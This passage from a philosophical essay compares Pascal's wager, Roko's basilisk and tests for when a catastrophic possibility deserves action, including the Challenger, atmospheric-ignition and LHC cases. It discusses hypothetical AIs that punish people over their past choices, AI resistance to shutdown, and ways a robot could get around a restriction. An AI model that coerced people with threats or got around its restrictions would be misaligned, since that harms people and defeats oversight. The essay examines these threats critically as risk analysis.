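Duncan prefers to replace infinity with a finite number *H*, large enough to outweigh anything in ordinary life. Hájek had objected that a perfect God would not settle for a finite reward when he could have made it larger, and that rival sects could keep promising larger rewards than each other. Duncan replies that *H* only represents the idea that salvation matters incomparably more than worldly goods, and is not a measurement of heaven.

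Let *p*₁ be the probability of the god who saves only Christians and *p*₂ the probability of the god who saves only sceptics. The Muslims' god saves neither group, so he contributes only ordinary value to their expected values:

Christian belief: *p*₁ × *H* + *a*

No religion: *p*₂ × *H* + *b*

Here *a* and *b* are the ordinary, finite values in each row, weighted by their probabilities. Christian belief has the higher expected value when *p*₁*H* + *a* is greater than *p*₂*H* + *b*, which means

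*p*₁ − *p*₂ > (*b* − *a*) / *H*.

The term *b* − *a* is what a person gives up in this life by believing. Since *H* is enormous, dividing by it leaves almost nothing, so in practice the better bet is the more probable god, even if both are unlikely. If *p*₁ is 0.00002 and *p*₂ is 0.00001, Christianity is by far the better bet.

If, instead of annihilating the people he rejects, each god sends them to hell, a harm of size *D*, then *H* + *D* replaces *H* in the formula and the threshold becomes even smaller.

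### Whether anyone can tell which god is more probable

Christians can cite the New Testament as evidence for a god who saves Christians, and no scripture describes a god who saves sceptics. Duncan admits this is an advantage but considers it very weak. Among other things, he points out that the Gospels contradict each other in places and that their writers were not eyewitnesses and wrote decades after the events.

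Duncan also has a moral argument against both gods. He thinks a perfectly good god would not exclude people from heaven for an honest belief. The philosopher Philip Quinn had argued that since nobody deserves heaven, God treats nobody unjustly by withholding it. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child in the class except one with red hair. None of the children had earned any candy, but the red-haired child still has a legitimate complaint. Duncan doesn't claim to have proved that such a god is impossible, so he gives each god a probability of at most a small fraction of 1%.

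Duncan then argues that the god who rewards sceptics is slightly less unjust. Pascal's wager is meant for people who don't have enough evidence to believe in God. It would be strange for a good god to provide too little evidence for Christianity and then save only the people who believed it anyway. Saving only the people who noticed the lack of evidence and withheld belief would also be strange, but it would at least reward a virtue. Scripture favours the god who rewards Christians, but morality favours the one who rewards sceptics. Duncan concludes that nobody can judge a difference as fine as 0.001%, in which case the wager supports neither belief nor unbelief.

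A Christian can object that the two gods are obviously not equally probable, because many people have reported reasons to believe in one, while philosophers invented the other to win an argument. Duncan needs the probabilities to be too close to rank, and the low upper limit on both doesn't show that they are. Probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million are both far below 1%, but the first is a thousand times as large, and the gap between them is enormous compared with a threshold close to zero.

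The moral argument also has less force if the god is imperfect, because a morally flawed god might well favour Christians for no good reason. Duncan replies that scripture doesn't support such a god, because no Christian worships a flawed one. But the Gospels could be right about whom God saves even if they are wrong about how good he is, and they would then still be evidence of the danger.

Whether these two gods cancel out depends mainly on how much weight a person gives the New Testament. Someone who gives it any real weight will probably think *p*₁ is larger, even after allowing for the moral argument, while someone who gives it almost no weight can reasonably refuse to say which is larger. Duncan says his moral objection applies even more strongly to a god who sends people to hell, so it lowers the probability of the threat that worries people most.

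### Machines that punish the opposite

For the basilisk, let *p*₁ be the probability of an AI that punishes people who did not help to build it, and *p*₂ the probability of one that punishes people who did, perhaps because it blames them for hastening a dangerous technology or wants to discourage giving in to threats. Suppose that helping is as bad as 100 bad days, and that either punishment is as bad as 10¹² of them. This time *H* is the size of the punishment, and neither AI offers a reward.

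| | Basilisk (*p*₁) | Opposite machine (*p*₂) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | −100 | −10¹² − 100 | −100 |
| Do not help | −10¹² | 0 | 0 |

Helping is better only if (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × 10¹² is greater than 100, so the basilisk has to be more probable than the opposite machine by more than 100 / 10¹², or 10⁻¹⁰. With the earlier illustrative figure of 0.0000144 for the basilisk, the results are:

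| Probability of the opposite machine | Expected benefit of helping, in bad days avoided |
|---|---|
| 0.0000143 | 99,900 |
| 0.0000143999 | 0 |
| 0.0000144 | −100 |
| 0.0000145 | −100,100 |

Nobody can estimate either probability this precisely. Changing one of the six steps used to calculate the basilisk's estimated probability from 0.3 to 0.31 would raise that probability by 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4,800 times the difference needed to decide the matter.

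An AI can usually achieve more of whatever it wants if it exists sooner, so many possible machines would welcome help and few would prefer a delay. A defender of the basilisk might argue that this makes *p*₁ larger, even without precise estimates. But welcoming help does not give a machine a motive to punish people afterwards, and the problem of bluffing applies to both machines.

The remaining possibility is a machine that punishes people because it thinks they deserve it. If it learned its ideas of justice from human writing, it would probably be harder on people who recklessly hurried a dangerous invention than on people who kept their savings. But it might also be grateful to those who built it. If anything, this seems to favour refusing, but it is much too vague to establish whether a difference near 10⁻¹⁰ is positive or negative.

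The two machines are also exact opposites only if helping means speeding up AI development. Roko's post was about donors who could reduce existential risks, and an AI that opposed recklessness might have no reason to punish someone who paid for careful safety research. An AI that punished people for giving in to threats might still punish that donor if they had acted out of fear of the basilisk.

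Pasternack argues that a sincere wagerer cannot choose a god who forbids wagering, because the choice breaks the god's only rule. Similarly, a person who refuses to help only because an AI might punish them for giving in to threats has given in to a threat. That is a good reason not to bet on such an AI, but it doesn't make the AI less probable. If it exists, it endangers everyone who decides out of fear of punishment, whichever AI they try to please, and spares people who never made the calculation.

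Serving the wrong god may be safer than serving the wrong AI. Jackson and Rogers discuss Homer Simpson's worry that people who go to the wrong church make the real God angrier every week. They reply that many religions ask for similar things, including prayer and help for the poor. They compare God to a parent with one child who brings a disappointing anniversary present and another who ignores the invitation and denies that the parent exists. The reply is sensible if the true God values sincere devotion, though some doctrines of hell say otherwise. It doesn't help with two AIs, one of which wants people to hurry and the other to wait, because an act that satisfies one offends the other.

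People could keep inventing machines forever, as in Thorstad's naming game. Jackson and Rogers point out that every decision involves infinitely many possibilities, and that people must always leave most of them out or group them together. But with stakes of 10¹² and a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, the choice of which machines to leave out could easily determine the answer.

### Equal probabilities and unknown ones

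Suppose someone counts the balls in an open urn and finds 50 red and 50 black. A sealed urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but nobody knows how many of each. Many people would put the chance of drawing red at one half for both urns. The count supports one half for the open urn, but for the sealed urn, one half only reflects the lack of any reason to favour red or black.

The difference appears when new information arrives. Someone draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back. The chance that the next ball from the open urn will be red is still one half. For the sealed urn, if every mixture was equally likely to begin with, it rises to about two thirds.

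Rival machines are like the sealed urn. If a person treats the two probabilities as equal, the punishments cancel, and the loss of 100 from helping makes not helping the better choice. But if that equality rests on ignorance, a faint hint could overturn it. If a new argument made the basilisk more probable by one in a billion, the added expected punishment would be ten times the loss from helping. A slightly better argument for the opposite machine would then reverse the decision.

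It is also unclear whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, notes that some people recommend a uniform distribution when there are no relevant data, but that most Bayesian statisticians seem to accept that all starting probabilities involve subjective judgment. The probabilities depend on how people divide the possibilities. If the only categories are "punishes people who did not help" and "punishes people who helped", each gets a half. If someone splits the second into machines that hate recklessness and machines that hate giving in to threats, and gives all three categories a third, punishment for helping becomes twice as likely as punishment for not helping, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

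A person can instead admit to having no single estimate. Suppose they know only that *p*₁ − *p*₂ lies between −10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵. The expected benefit of helping is then anywhere from about −10 million bad days to about +10 million, so the calculation can't settle whether to help. This is close to Duncan's view of the gods. It removes the argument that the person must obey, though it doesn't prove that they may ignore the threat. They have to decide on other grounds, such as the certainty of 100 bad days if they help, or whether hurrying the AI would endanger other people.

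### Hansson's two tests

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a way to examine such threats without assigning probabilities. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2004) discusses nanotechnology, whose critics warned of mind control and self-replicating robots while its enthusiasts promised cures for major diseases. Both sides relied on what he calls mere possibility arguments, which have the form "*A* can lead to *B*, *B* would be terrible, so do not do *A*."

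Such arguments can be reasonable. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to believe that it is, but he should still put it down.

The trouble is that people can produce an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost any action might start a social conflict that ends in war. People may therefore consider only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, or only those that suit their existing opinions. Hansson's tests make them look for possibilities that point the other way:

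- **Alternative effects.** Could the same action have an opposite effect that is no less plausible and at least as important? Flying robots the size of insects might be used as weapons, but they might also gather intelligence that helps to prevent a war.
- **Alternative causes.** Is the bad effect just as plausible without the action? Critics feared that nanotechnology would divide those who had it from those who did not, but any useful new technology could do that.

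The pistol passes both tests. Pulling the trigger has no comparable chance of saving the visitor's life, and putting the pistol down makes him much less likely to be shot.

The warning "You can't rule out hell, so join our church" fails both tests. Staying outside might please a god who values honest doubt, and joining might lead to another religion's hell. A preacher can improve the argument with evidence, as in a similar exchange Hansson describes. Someone warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill, and the smoker replies that newspapers say the same of eggs and milk. The first speaker then cites research showing that about half of smokers die early from smoking, which makes the warning more than a possibility. The preacher would likewise need evidence that supports this church's account of who goes to hell over the other accounts. If a listener finds that evidence convincing, the opposite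 possibilities are no longer equally plausible and the warning can pass.

The basilisk also fails both tests. Refusing to help might protect someone from a machine that punishes recklessness, and helping might bring about a machine that tortures them anyway. Future machines might also punish people for other things. One that cared about animals might punish people who ate them, and it wouldn't need an unusual decision theory to have a motive. Roko tried to show why failing to help is special, but the problem of bluffing undermines the argument.

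Hansson counts two effects as equally plausible if people cannot tell which is more plausible, so his tests give the same result for the open urn and the sealed one. He adds that a tie removes the original argument but does not prove that people should do the opposite. Betz calls arguments of this kind "weak and preliminary" because more detailed considerations can make them obsolete. That seems right, so a threat that fails today could pass later if someone found a reason to think one machine or god more probable than its opposite.

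The worry that people could lose control of AI does better on the test of alternative causes, since people can only lose control of a superintelligence if someone builds one. The test of alternative effects is harder for it to pass, because powerful AI might also prevent deaths or even other catastrophes. The possibility of disaster alone therefore isn't enough to decide whether to build it. People have to compare how likely the good and bad effects are, and experiments on current AI systems can inform that comparison.

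## Proposed tests for when a possibility becomes serious

Hansson's tests only eliminate warnings that have equally plausible opposites, so a warning can pass them with very little evidence. Other philosophers of risk have proposed standards that demand more than bare possibility but less than proof. Most of these come from the debate about the precautionary principle, a formal version of "better safe than sorry". In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, part of the motive was that officials had often ignored hazards such as asbestos because nobody had proved the harm, and by the time researchers did, it was too late to prevent much of it.

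The declaration leaves open how much evidence a threat needs before it counts.

### A principle that defeats itself

The lowest possible standard would be to act against any catastrophe that might conceivably happen. The philosopher Neil Manson argued in a 2002 paper that this "catastrophe principle" fails in the same way as Pascal's wager. *Pascal's Wager*, a set of student notes on his argument, compares the two. Prevention involves a limited loss whether or not the threat is real, while doing nothing risks an unlimited one, so prevention seems better at any probability above zero. But the preventive measure might itself cause a catastrophe, just as worshipping one god might anger a rival god.

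If a catastrophe only has to be conceivable to justify a remedy, someone can always describe a possibility that counts against the remedy. Suppose a government bans fossil fuels because burning them might conceivably make the Earth uninhabitable. The ban might conceivably wreck the world economy and start a nuclear war, so the catastrophe principle both requires the ban and forbids it. According to *Final paper for PHIL321*, a student essay, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner shares this concern.

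Most defenders of precaution can accept this argument, because they never wanted every conceivable harm to count. The philosopher Daniel Steel uses the problem to set the standard of evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a version of the precautionary principle must not recommend against its own precautions, and that people should choose the least demanding standard that meets this condition. A standard low enough to justify helping the basilisk would also justify refusing, because another machine might punish the people who helped. The standard would have to rise until the evidence favoured one machine over the other.

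Steel's rule can show that a standard of evidence is too low, but a standard that passes may still admit baseless claims if nobody has yet thought of the opposing baseless claims.

### Shue's three conditions

The philosopher Henry Shue wanted to show that people must sometimes act against a danger even if nobody can calculate its probability. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, gives three conditions that are together enough to require prompt and robust action:

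1. **Massive loss.** The possible losses are enormous.
2. **Threshold likelihood.** The losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can give a precise probability, because (a) people understand well how they would happen and (b) the conditions for that mechanism to work are accumulating.
3. **Non-excessive costs.** Prevention does not cost too much.

Shue calls the second condition the "anti-paranoia requirement". An outline of his earlier chapter, *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, gives the example of all the oxygen on Earth bursting into flame. That would be a disaster, but nobody knows of any mechanism that could cause it, so nobody has to prepare for it. Climate change meets the requirement because scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet and can measure it building up in the air.

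Once a threat meets all three conditions, Shue thinks people should stop asking exactly how probable it is. The losses would be so terrible that people should bring the probability as close to zero as they can, stopping only when further prevention would have an inordinate cost or when they find compelling evidence that the danger was unlikely after all. He also warns that not knowing a probability is no reason to assume it is small.

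Under the third condition, whether a cost is excessive depends on the size of the possible loss and on what else the money could be used for. A cost that would be excessive for preventing one extra hurricane a year might be reasonable for saving dozens of major cities from the sea. But Shue would not require paying it if that meant leaving millions of people to starve.

Neither hell nor the basilisk meets the second condition. Believers may know a great deal about their doctrine of hell, but nobody can observe the conditions for it accumulating. Nobody understands how a superintelligence would come to punish people for the past, and although progress in AI brings such a machine closer, it does not explain why the machine would have that motive. Loss of control is a better candidate because researchers can study whether systems resist shutdown, but experts still disagree about whether the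 mechanism would lead to catastrophe.

A threat that fails Shue's test may still warrant action. His conditions are sufficient for a duty to act, but he leaves open the possibility of other reasons for acting.

A danger may also meet the test too late to be prevented. In *Deadly Delays*, Shue doubted that the most extreme climate disasters met his second condition. One of these was the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which an official assessment in 2007 did not consider likely in the 21st century. By 2015 he was citing new research that suggested the collapse had already begun and would continue over the next two or three centuries whatever people did. If so, the last chance to prevent it had passed before most people knew about the danger. Shue takes this as a reason to act as soon as a danger meets his conditions, but it is also a reason to act on some dangers before they meet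 them.

### Gardiner's realistic outcomes

Gardiner's version of precaution uses a rule called maximin, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken alone, maximin is far too cautious, as an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows:

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin selects A because its worst result is 6 and B's is 5. But if Scenario 1 has a probability of 0.99, choosing A would be absurd, because its expected value is 6.99 and B's is 14.9.

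Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, partly drawn from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. People cannot know the probabilities, or have very insecure information about them.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are in some suitable sense realistic.

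Buying insurance often meets these conditions. A family that insures its house pays a premium it would hardly miss to avoid a loss it could not afford.

Hell and the basilisk fit less well, even for someone who finds them realistic. Insurance works because it guarantees the family a minimum, but with rival gods or rival machines, every choice risks some punishment. If the worst outcomes are equally bad whatever people choose, maximin gives no reason to prefer one choice over another.

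To use maximin, people first have to define "realistic" and decide which outcomes qualify. The first condition is in some tension with the fourth, because people who know nothing about how likely an outcome is have no grounds for calling it realistic. Gardiner's conditions make more sense if people have some evidence about an outcome but not enough for a useful estimate of its probability. For example, an astronomer might know that a comet could hit the Earth but not whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

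The bioethicist David Resnik says people should take reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". He judges plausibility by criteria such as precedent, analogy, explanatory power and coherence with other knowledge. In his sense, a threat can be plausible even if it will almost certainly never happen. These criteria help, but people can disagree about them too. For example, a Christian may see the resurrection as a precedent for life after death, but an atheist would not.

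*There is no core to precaution* objects to the search for one rule. It argues that a variety of precautionary practices in navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak to strong. This may well be right about precaution in general, but it is less helpful to someone deciding about a threat for which no such practices exist.

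### Betz's ranking of possibilities

Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science, tries to make "possible" more precise without assigning probabilities. He compares each scenario with background knowledge, meaning what people currently have good reason to accept. There are three results:

- **Verified possibilities.** Someone has shown that the scenario is consistent with background knowledge.
- **Unverified possibilities.** People have described the scenario, but nobody has shown it to be either consistent or inconsistent with that knowledge.
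- **Falsified possibilities.** Someone has shown that the scenario conflicts with that knowledge.

*Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* explains that verifying a possibility shows only that the scenario is consistent with what people know, not that it is true.

Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, warns against treating unverified possibilities as impossible. In 2001, the UN's climate panel based its range for future sea level solely on models that left out an important cause, the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range made the future look more certain than it was. Later reports also gave upper limits that did not depend only on the models. Betz thinks it is equally wrong to call something possible just because a model produced it, since models contain assumptions known to be false.

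The basilisk probably belongs among the unverified possibilities. A machine that recreated the memories of someone who left no trace would conflict with what we know, but one that punished people who were still alive might not. Showing that each part of the story is possible would not show that the parts are possible together, just as a coin can land heads or tails but not both in one toss. Someone would have to show that a superintelligence could combine benevolence with the right decision theory and a reason not to bluff, and nobody has.

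Which of Betz's categories hell belongs in depends on what counts as background knowledge. Some theists think they know that God has revealed that hell exists, while some atheists think they know that minds cannot survive without brains. The categories cannot settle which of these claims, if either, is known, though they make clear that the two sides would have to settle this to agree on where hell belongs.

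In *What's the worst case?* (2019), the climate scientist Judith Curry adapts these categories into a longer scale, with events that have happened before under comparable conditions near the top. She calls an outcome "borderline impossible" if experts seriously disagree about whether it is possible. A "plausible" worst case may include at most one borderline assumption, but a "possible" one may combine several if it survives attempts to refute it. The basilisk combines several such assumptions, including a motive for punishing the past and, in most versions, the power to recreate the dead, so it could be at most a "possible" worst case.

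An objection to any test based on consistency is that it is easier to pass when people know less about the subject. People know enough about bridges to rule out most stories about how one might behave, but they know so little about superintelligences or gods that they can rule out very little. Betz's ranking is useful for deciding what to investigate, but a middle rank gives little guidance on how much anyone should spend. Curry points out that unverified possibilities may still be the most informative ones for risk managers.

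### How the cost of a mistake changes the standard

Anyone who judges a warning can err by dismissing a real danger or by responding to a false one. Philosophers call the chance of such errors inductive risk, and many think the standard of evidence should depend on how bad each error would be.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on how familiar this is. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one could kill the patient. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go free because convicting an innocent person is such a serious mistake.

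Let *M* be the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the danger has a probability of *p*, and responding would remove it, then dismissing the warning has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, counting only the costs of mistakes. Responding is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm is as bad as missing the danger, people should respond when the danger is more likely than not. If missing the danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should respond when its probability is above 1%.

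The formula lowers the bar for action without treating the danger as more likely. Some philosophers have gone further and proposed giving extra weight to evidence of harm. Critics reply that this will distort people's beliefs. Toxicologists avoid this problem by often dividing the dose that seems safe in animals by 100 to get a limit for humans. They need not believe that humans are 100 times as sensitive, and they can change the limit when they get better evidence.

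The formula also explains why different levels of attention need different amounts of evidence. A lifetime of religious observance might be 10,000 times as great a burden to an unbeliever as an afternoon of reading about hell, so the threshold for observance is up to 10,000 times as high. However, the reading helps only if it could change what the person does.

But if *M* is infinite, the threshold falls to zero and Pascal's problem returns. People can use inductive risk to decide how far to lower the standard of evidence for a threat that has some credible support. The support is still necessary, because otherwise anyone could lower the standard by describing a worse threat.

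### Price and the Challenger disaster

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks this principle needs a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and suggests "big bang, low bar".

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rockets, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a seal failure could kill people. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the forecast was too cold to launch. Their managers first agreed to recommend a delay. But NASA officials objected, and one asked sarcastically whether he should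 wait until April. The managers then overruled the engineers.

NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Even a much lower chance would have justified waiting for warmer weather, since a delay would have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives.

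Price thinks the journal *Nature* made a similar mistake in 2023, when an editorial told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on the harm AI was already doing. He argues that if AI could kill eight billion people, the bar for taking the risk seriously should be extremely low. He suggests the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. But it is unclear whether the equivalent of a flight would be a single new model, a year of development, or the whole technology.

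One objection is that the engineers had real evidence for their probabilities, while people who worry about AI are guessing. Price replies that this is only a difference of degree. Nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed estimates from experts. Someone who refuses to estimate still has to decide, because carrying on as before is also a choice.

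This is partly convincing, but the two cases differ greatly in degree. The Thiokol engineers had helped design the system, understood how cold affected the seals, and knew that the next morning would be freezing. Their knowledge came very close to meeting Shue's tests of mechanism and accumulating conditions. AI experts, by contrast, are predicting the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet.

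Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities mattered whenever the stakes were large enough, NASA could never have launched anything. Price calls this a reasonable point but replies that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. Price also argues that the objection does not apply to AI, because experts give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny.

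Price concedes in the first answer that "big bang, low bar" is not enough. People also need a way to decide whose warnings count, which the principle doesn't provide. Some leading researchers are worried about AI, although others disagree. Even experts who fear an AI catastrophe rarely expect it to take the form of the basilisk, and Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, gave detailed reasons for doubting that threat. Theologians know the doctrines of hell best, but Clifford's doubt about how a prophet could know such things applies to them too.

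Price also argues that people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk should bear a heavier burden of proof than those who want to take it seriously. That seems fair when taking it seriously means research or a short delay. It is less obviously fair when the response could itself do great harm, because then either choice could lead to catastrophe.

### Dangers that simple models leave out

Someone who accepts a low bar may still ask for a demonstration. Could researchers not build a small, clear model in which an AI destroys humanity, and check whether the argument works? The requirements that Kovarik and colleagues set for such a model come from the steps of the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction:

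1. People can't specify exactly what they value, because ideas such as "happy" or "alive" are so hard to define in physical terms.
2. An AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to take its surroundings apart for resources.
3. Humans depend on those surroundings, so enough disruption would kill them.
4. Restrictions on the AI would fail, because the world offers too many ways around them.

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could rub out the chalk, persuade a person to do things for it, or build a second robot that wasn't given the order.

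In a useful model, each step must be able to succeed or fail. If an AI in a simple game has two buttons marked "help" and "harm", the game's designers have already defined harm, so a good result would not test the first step. Likewise, a chalk circle that nothing can erase would guarantee that the restriction works. But each feature researchers add to fix this makes the model harder to analyze.

A sceptic who insists on a clear demonstration could therefore wait forever, even if the danger is real. Suppose simple models would fail to show extinction 99% of the time if there is no danger and 95% if there is. Someone who starts with a 50% credence in the danger should lower it only to about 49% if the models don't show extinction, so the sceptic would be wrong to treat that result as reassuring.

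Supporters of the argument cannot treat it as confirmation either. Kovarik and colleagues also leave researchers two ways to make progress. Their claim is about goals pursued to an extreme that real AIs may never reach, so researchers can ask how strongly an AI would have to pursue a goal to be dangerous. They can also split the argument into parts and study each with a manageable model. For example, they can study whether an AI tries to get around a restriction without simulating the whole world.

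This defence would do little to support the basilisk. The two-player table for Alice and Bob already includes the main dispute about Roko's argument, and it does not show that the threat would work. A more complicated model might show that, but someone would have to explain which missing feature would change the result.

### Questions the standards share

Although these philosophers disagree about the details, much of what they propose comes down to five questions about a threat:

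- **Mechanism:** Does anyone understand how it would happen, step by step?
- **Precursors:** Can people observe the conditions for it building up, or has something like it happened before?
- **Independent support:** Do people with relevant knowledge, or separate kinds of evidence, point to the same danger?
- **Openness to checking:** Could anyone find out that part of the story is wrong before it is too late?
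- **Cost of response:** What would people give up by responding, and could the response cause a similar disaster?

These answers can conflict. Shue's demand for a well-understood mechanism excludes fantasies, but dismissing every threat without one would be the mistake Betz describes, treating something as impossible because nobody has shown it to be possible. For example, nobody in 1900 could have described how a nuclear weapon would work.

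Price and Shue also treat very large stakes differently. Under Price's principle, the bar for taking a possible disaster seriously keeps falling as the disaster gets worse. Shue's principle requires a threat to reach a threshold first, and the severity of the threat doesn't help it do so. The difference matters a great deal for hell, where the punishment is as large as anyone could imagine and there are no observable precursors.

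A smaller dispute is whether the principle should include cost. As Shue reports, the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols would leave it out and consider cost only when choosing what to do. Shue includes it because he wants to identify when people are required to act, and nobody can be required to act regardless of the cost. For threats as poorly supported as the basilisk, his approach seems safer, since the cost of complying is often the strongest reason to refuse.

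The requirement that a threat be open to checking conflicts most directly with Kovarik and colleagues' argument. Real and imaginary dangers may both be hard to check. People can reasonably excuse a missing test when someone explains in advance why it would fail and offers a smaller test instead. Researchers who worry about loss of control can often do this. Defenders of the basilisk have not, and a believer in hell could do it only for related claims, such as whether a particular miracle happened.

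## How unprecedented dangers have been judged in practice

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb had to judge whether exploding one might set fire to the air. People have since faced similar questions about a particle collider, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and AI systems that could escape human control. None of the feared catastrophes had ever happened, and the most direct way to test for any of them was to risk causing it.

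### Igniting the atmosphere

Edward Teller raised the danger at a meeting in Berkeley that summer. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller noticed that the heat might make light nuclei fuse, as happens inside stars. Most of the air is nitrogen, and if nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused and released enough energy to make their neighbours fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

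Hans Bethe, who was also at the meeting, worked on the problem while Oppenheimer was away. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and that this quickly persuaded Teller.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first bomb test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. It loses energy by giving off x-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. Konopinski and his colleagues divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor. The fire goes out if this factor is above 1.

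Konopinski and his colleagues had no measurements of how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, they assumed that any two nuclei close enough to touch would react. Even then the safety factor stayed above 1, although it fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. Air around a bomb reaches only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke, and nitrogen hardly fuses at that temperature. Konopinski's team also calculated that heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius to the dangerous temperatures would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of material. The first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

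"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) still admitted a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than the one it analyzed, and asked for more research. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that they fused less often than the 1946 calculation had assumed. Because of secrecy, nobody told the physicists directly why the measurements mattered.

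Popular accounts often put the odds of destroying the world at three in a million. That figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported that Compton would let the project continue only if the chance was lower than that. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe insisted that ignition was impossible. The calculation couldn't have produced such odds, because it compares amounts of energy. To turn that comparison into odds, someone would have to judge how likely the physics was to be wrong.

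Stars also provided evidence. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put online in 2020, long after his death, Bethe points out that the centres of ordinary stars are about 20 million degrees, much hotter than the material around a bomb. Nuclear reactions should therefore be rarer near a bomb than in stars, which take billions of years to burn their fuel.

Compton and Oppenheimer had decided to continue work on the bomb while the physicists checked the danger, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them with taking the danger seriously but criticizes how they judged it. Secrecy prevented outside review, and the people doing the calculations wanted the bomb to work. He thinks the project should have asked a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping, and a second group to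 analyze the problem independently.

Ord also points to a later mistake at the same laboratory. In 1954 its scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 5 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. An error that large would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6, though it would have mattered much less at the temperatures the first bombs could reach, where the margin was far wider. The physicists were probably right to accept the risk of igniting the atmosphere, but a handful of people made that decision for everyone else. At the first test, in July 1945, the chemist James Conant saw white light fill the sky and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

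### Black holes at a particle collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the Earth and gradually swallow it. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed Hawking radiation, so critics asked what would happen if it did not occur.

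The Earth has survived billions of years of collisions with cosmic rays, fast particles from space, at even higher energies than a collider's. This does not by itself show that colliders are safe, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would keep moving at enormous speed and might pass straight through the planet. One made in a collider could be slow enough for the Earth to capture.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this in three stages:

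1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay rapidly.
2. A black hole that did not decay would probably keep its electric charge. The Earth would already have stopped charged ones that cosmic rays had made, so its survival suggests that they are harmless. The collider is a new danger only if black holes lose their charge but fail to evaporate, which known physics makes unlikely.
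3. If they do behave that way, very dense stars such as white dwarfs would capture the ones that cosmic rays make. Any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also destroy those stars quickly, yet astronomers can see very old ones. Otherwise, consuming the Earth would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime.

CERN's scientific advisers accepted that there was no danger, and the collider went ahead. Mangano worked at CERN, so once again the people checking the risk had an interest in the result. But this time they published their argument, so anyone could look for mistakes.

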